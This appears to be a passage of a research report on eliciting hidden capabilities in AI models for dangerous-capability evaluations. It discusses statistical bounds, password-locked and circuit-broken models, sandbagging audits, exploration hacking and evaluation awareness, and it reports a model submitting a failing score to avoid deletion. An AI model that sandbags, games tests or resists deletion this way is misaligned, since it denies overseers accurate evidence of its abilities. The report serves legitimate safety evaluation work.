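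If the score rises only when the evaluator trains many parameters on a large and varied dataset, it becomes more likely that training taught the model a new skill. But a test like SynLogic mixes many kinds of puzzle, and the model may only have needed a separate cue for each. Evaluators can check this by scoring each kind separately and by sampling the original model many times to see whether it ever succeeds. If it solves a puzzle once in 200 attempts, and a lucky guess is unlikely, it already had some way of finding the answer.

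If training also fails, the evaluator still can't be sure that the ability is absent. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems that the model never solves, and supervised fine-tuning of very few parameters can miss an ability that reinforcement learning would bring out. The evaluator could start with easier problems of the same kind, or train on correct solutions from another source. Training on those solutions can teach the model the task, so success would show that the model can learn the task, but not that it could already do it.

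## Using a low ceiling as evidence that a model cannot do something

A low best-single-example score may look like evidence that a model is safe to release. Suppose the evaluator has set a danger threshold, a score on some test above which the model could help to cause serious harm. The argument then runs:

1. No demonstration in the corpus raises the model's score above the threshold.
2. People who use the model will not find a method that works much better.
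3. Therefore the model, as deployed, cannot do the task well enough to be dangerous.

Testers who find a low ceiling can conclude that no user could get a dangerous result with the skill, money and access users are likely to have. They can also conclude that the model lacks the ability, whatever prompts it receives after release. The second conclusion is much stronger, because a model could have an ability that neither testers nor users know how to bring out, and show it later when conditions change.

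### Whether the score is really below the threshold

The evaluator should compare the threshold with the highest raw score in the search, not the winning example's held-out score, because overestimating the ceiling is the safer error here.

An example can score below the danger threshold by chance even when its true accuracy is above it. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the best of 1,000 examples scores 40%. With 200 questions, the union bound gives a margin of 16 points, so the true accuracy of some example could be as high as 56%. With 2,000 questions, the margin is 5 points, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that every example in the corpus has a true accuracy below the threshold.

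An average may also be the wrong measure for a user who needs only one success and can recognise it. The best score on each question is closer to what matters to that user.

The test must also resemble the deployment whose risk is being estimated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on some measure of a model's risk in a particular deployment. In its example, the measure is based on how many backdoors a model inserts into a developer's code. Researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A red team, which plays the attacker, prompts the model to carry out promising attacks, and the researchers use the results to estimate the number of backdoors in real use. A search over demonstrations could do some of the red team's work, but it would not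 show that the problems resemble real programming jobs or justify inferring harm from test scores.

### What users could achieve

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, though the techniques are often the same. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the worst that people could do with a model if they prompted it, fine-tuned it or built software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst that the model might do if something in deployment triggers behaviour that did not appear in testing. In both cases, the evaluator tests a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents.

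For the claim about users, a red team usually stands in for likely attackers, and the evaluator compares its labour and skill with theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and are probably more skilled. An exhaustive search compares well on labour, since few individuals would make 200,000 calls to test one-example prompts. But every call tries the same kind of prompt, so the search does not cover other methods, such as adding a second example or giving the model tools and letting it check its work.

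Those other methods can improve performance substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation helped as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. An evaluator could likewise name the attacker that a search represents, such as someone who can write a good prompt but cannot build an agent.

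The claim that users cannot get a model to do something also depends on their access to it. If they can reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the scores rise. Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and testing each. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it when someone publishes a better method. A low single-example score is then very weak evidence of what users could achieve.

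### What the model might do

The claim about the model requires generalization-bounding elicitation. Redwood Research sets out an argument for relying on prompts, and another for relying on fine-tuning.

The argument for prompts starts with a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The developer lists ways this model might still underperform. It might be averse to harmful tasks, imitate what a human would do when it could do better, or sandbag (underperform on purpose). The developer argues that helpful-only training removed most of these behaviours and that the rest are unlikely.

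This argument works best for behaviours that would also have appeared during training. A general aversion to harm would probably be removed by a few dangerous tasks in the training data. Sandbagging may not have appeared, since a model could confine it to a few important tests that never occur in training. An exhaustive search adds little to this part of the argument. It mainly reduces the chance that the model scored badly because it misunderstood the task or the answer format.

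Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood Research doubted that the models of the time could do targeted sandbagging.

If the developer cannot rule sandbagging out, Redwood Research's other argument relies on fine-tuning the model for the particular dangerous task. The developer trains on some examples of the task and tests on others, then has to show three things:

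- a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform in training
- underperforming in training earns a lower reward or a higher error
- training then removes the behaviour

Redwood Research considers it likely that supervised training would remove the sandbagging it penalises, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model could learn from few examples. The other two points are harder to establish. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them. If one of the other five tasks is to collude with another AI system, a model could sandbag on that task alone, and training would not penalise it. The developer could train on collusion too, but that might teach the model to collude.

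Demonstrations written by humans can also limit a model's performance. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Agents trained to imitate the humans might have done worse. Similarly, every demonstration in a human-written corpus may show a method that suits people better than the model.

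Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it allows exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying good strategies so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research thinks people could often counter this by naming a strategy and telling the model to try it.

### The best case for the search

The strongest reason to use an exhaustive search is that other people can check it. The evaluator can publish every prompt and score, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat the work. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A search with a fixed corpus and template requires much less craft. Outside evaluators can also run it without access to the weights, since they only need to send prompts and read the answers.

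A high score from the search is also easier to interpret than a high score after fine-tuning, because a single example is unlikely to have taught the model the task. If the best example's held-out score is above the threshold, ordinary users could probably get dangerous performance from the model too, and the developer has good reason to act.

The search is much better for detecting a dangerous capability than for ruling one out. Repeating a search that produced a low score confirms that these demonstrations do not work, but if the corpus lacks the right kind of prompt, every evaluator who uses it will miss the same capability.

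### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can test elicitation methods on a model they have trained to hide an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the mathematics experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics imitated one with 1 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. The model's performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

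Prompts with one to ten worked examples did not unlock the mathematics model, although it had not been trained to resist them. Paraphrases of the password and two simple jailbreaks also failed, and only prompts very close to the password worked. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this took a few hundred demonstrations.

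The quality of the demonstrations mattered even with fine-tuning. When a weaker model supplied the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore questioned how much Anthropic could conclude from tests of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning usually worked if the locked model sometimes answered correctly, but it could fail completely if the model almost never did.

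*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used password-locked models and a harder variety, circuit-broken models, whose internal activity was also trained to differ when the password is absent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the study found both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

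In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on both kinds of model. The fine-tuning in this table changed only a small adapter, and its scores are averages over five runs.

| Model from *The Elicitation Game* | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2% |
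| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1% | 34.0% |

For the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that the fine-tuning used too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on four demonstrations in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The locks also differed, and a prompt that opens one lock may fail on another.

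Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that they had simply told to underperform. The scores below are for MMLU.

| Model told to underperform | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Five examples brought out more of Qwen's ability than fine-tuning did, but they lowered Mistral's score. An evaluator who had tried them only on Qwen would have trusted them far too much.

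Mistral's score of 15.6% is well below the 25% or so that guessing would get on questions with four options. A model that scores that low must often be using information about the right answer to avoid it. Evaluators should therefore look at the lowest scores in a search as well as the highest, and retest the lowest-scoring candidates on new questions, since some of 1,000 candidates will fall below chance by luck.

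Other methods intervene on the model's internals. Niyigaba and colleagues recovered much of the hidden performance by switching off selected components. Le and colleagues changed the model's internal activity as it answered, and recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models without changing the weights. The same approach failed on a circuit-broken model. These methods need access to the model's internals, which a search over prompts does not, and their success too depends on how the model hides its ability.

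None of these studies searched single examples exhaustively. Greenblatt and colleagues tried different numbers of examples in the prompt, and Niyigaba and colleagues always used five. We therefore don't know how often the best of 1,000 examples would unlock a model that a few ordinary ones failed to unlock.

### A blind test of evaluators

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI tested whether evaluators could find out for themselves. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify those two.

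The blue team first had 160 working hours to study the models without training them. It mostly read the models' answers and prompted them with worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless it received a password. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than some honest models' scores.

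Cedar also undermines the idea that a sandbagging model will have a suspicious pattern of scores. It copied a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary.

The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test, it trained the model on a single solution written by Claude Opus 4, then kept the version that scored highest on the test. This raised Cedar's score above the level that its password unlocked, and the blue team identified it as sandbagging. The team had no time to train Oak, the other sandbagging model, on the hacking challenges, the only test where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues did so later, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

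The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was not ability that the red team had locked behind the password. One honest model also gained 10 points on a hard science test. Fine-tuning on one example therefore removed the underperformance but did not reliably show which models had been underperforming. On noughts and crosses, the fine-tuning raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. A search over single examples in the prompt could overestimate a model's ability in the same way if a demonstration contains an answer that works on every question.

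The fine-tuning data also had to match the test. One science example raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its score on those challenges. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed on only one, so training on the others gave Oak nothing to unlearn.

### Why deliberate underperformance breaks the inference

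Searching over many examples is useful because they fail for different reasons. One may leave the task unclear, another may encourage a bad habit, and a third may avoid both problems. But if a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, every example fails for the same reason, and adding more doesn't help.

Suppose that, before the search, the evaluator assigns a 50% chance that the model lacks the ability, a 45% chance that it has the ability and would show it with a suitable example, and a 5% chance that it has the ability and will hide it in any test. If the search has a 90% chance of revealing an ability the model isn't hiding, a low result reduces the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 16%. A corpus large enough to raise the 90% to 99% would reduce it to 10%. No corpus could reduce it below about 9%, because a model that hides the ability will get a low result in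 every search.

The trigger may also lie in a part of the prompt that the search never changes. Oak underperformed when its tool description was indented with the usual four spaces and performed well with two. A search with the usual template would put four spaces in every prompt, so Oak could have failed with every demonstration in the corpus. Varying the template might have helped with Oak but not with Cedar, whose password was a string of special tokens that no ordinary demonstration would contain.

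A model can hide an ability even when no password is involved. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to give wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% on school science questions without that suggestion and 4% with it, even when the suggestion used wording that had not appeared in training.

Researchers made all these models underperform. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, reports that models can sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a case closer to spontaneous sandbagging. A model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told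 it to preserve itself.

IAPS also cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it, although recognising the test does not mean that it will. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that this awareness weakens evaluations as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

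Success at unlocking locked models doesn't fully resolve these concerns. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a natural hidden ability may be harder to bring out than the ones in their models, because they had trained those models to perform well with the password. Redwood Research adds that such tests can only check for abilities that researchers already know how to reveal. It still considers success on several kinds of locked model reasonably strong evidence for an elicitation method, provided there is also a good theoretical reason to expect the method to work.

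### What evaluators report about their efforts

Evaluators now face more pressure to show how hard they tried to elicit a model's abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. The code's examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and more computation for each answer. A search over single examples covers only part of prompt engineering, so it is unlikely to meet the requirement on its own.

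The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared this requirement with what companies had reported. Its examples include flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cybersecurity tests, and success within five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In a checklist for its own elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot, keep test data from leaking into the method and try a full range of prompting techniques. The institute also reports negative results, which is especially useful here because a low ceiling is a negative result.

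Other proposals concern what evaluators publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its developers found that published reports often lacked the information outsiders need to judge a test. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it. For an exhaustive search, registration would stop the evaluator from changing the corpus, template or threshold after seeing the scores.

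### A model report

The table shows what an evaluator could publish after a search, with invented results. The danger threshold is 50%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version; one answer per question, always using the most likely next token |
| Corpus | 1,000 solved problems written by four specialists; near-copies of test questions removed |
| Template | An instruction, one solved problem, then the question; full text attached |
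| Candidates (*N*) | 1,000 demonstrations, plus the empty prompt |
| Search questions (*Q*) | 1,000, with open answers that are very hard to guess |
| Score distribution | Lowest 13%, median 21%, highest 31%; 90% of scores between 17% and 25% |
| Best-single-example score (*M*) | 31%, with a margin of 7 points that covers every candidate |
| Per-question best score | 64% |
| Held-out scores, on 1,000 new questions | 29% with the winning example, 18% with the empty prompt |
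| Fine-tuning on 500 solved problems | 61% on the same held-out questions |
| Registered in advance | Threshold, corpus, template, scoring rule and both sets of questions |

From these results, we can say with 95% confidence that no demonstration in the corpus, used alone in this template, gives a true accuracy above about 38% on such questions. The results also show that the model can answer about 29% of them with one example, give or take 3 points.

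The claim about users holds only for people who use similar one-example prompts and cannot check the answers. For people who can, the relevant figure is the per-question best score of 64%. Anyone who can fine-tune the model might reach 61%, so the results do not support releasing the weights.

The results do not show that the model lacks the ability. The best example recovered only 26% of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. Training only a few parameters could help show how much of the remaining gap is ability that the search missed. If fine-tuning had reached only 33%, the evidence that the model lacks the ability would be much stronger, but a model that hid the ability during both the search and the training could produce the same numbers.
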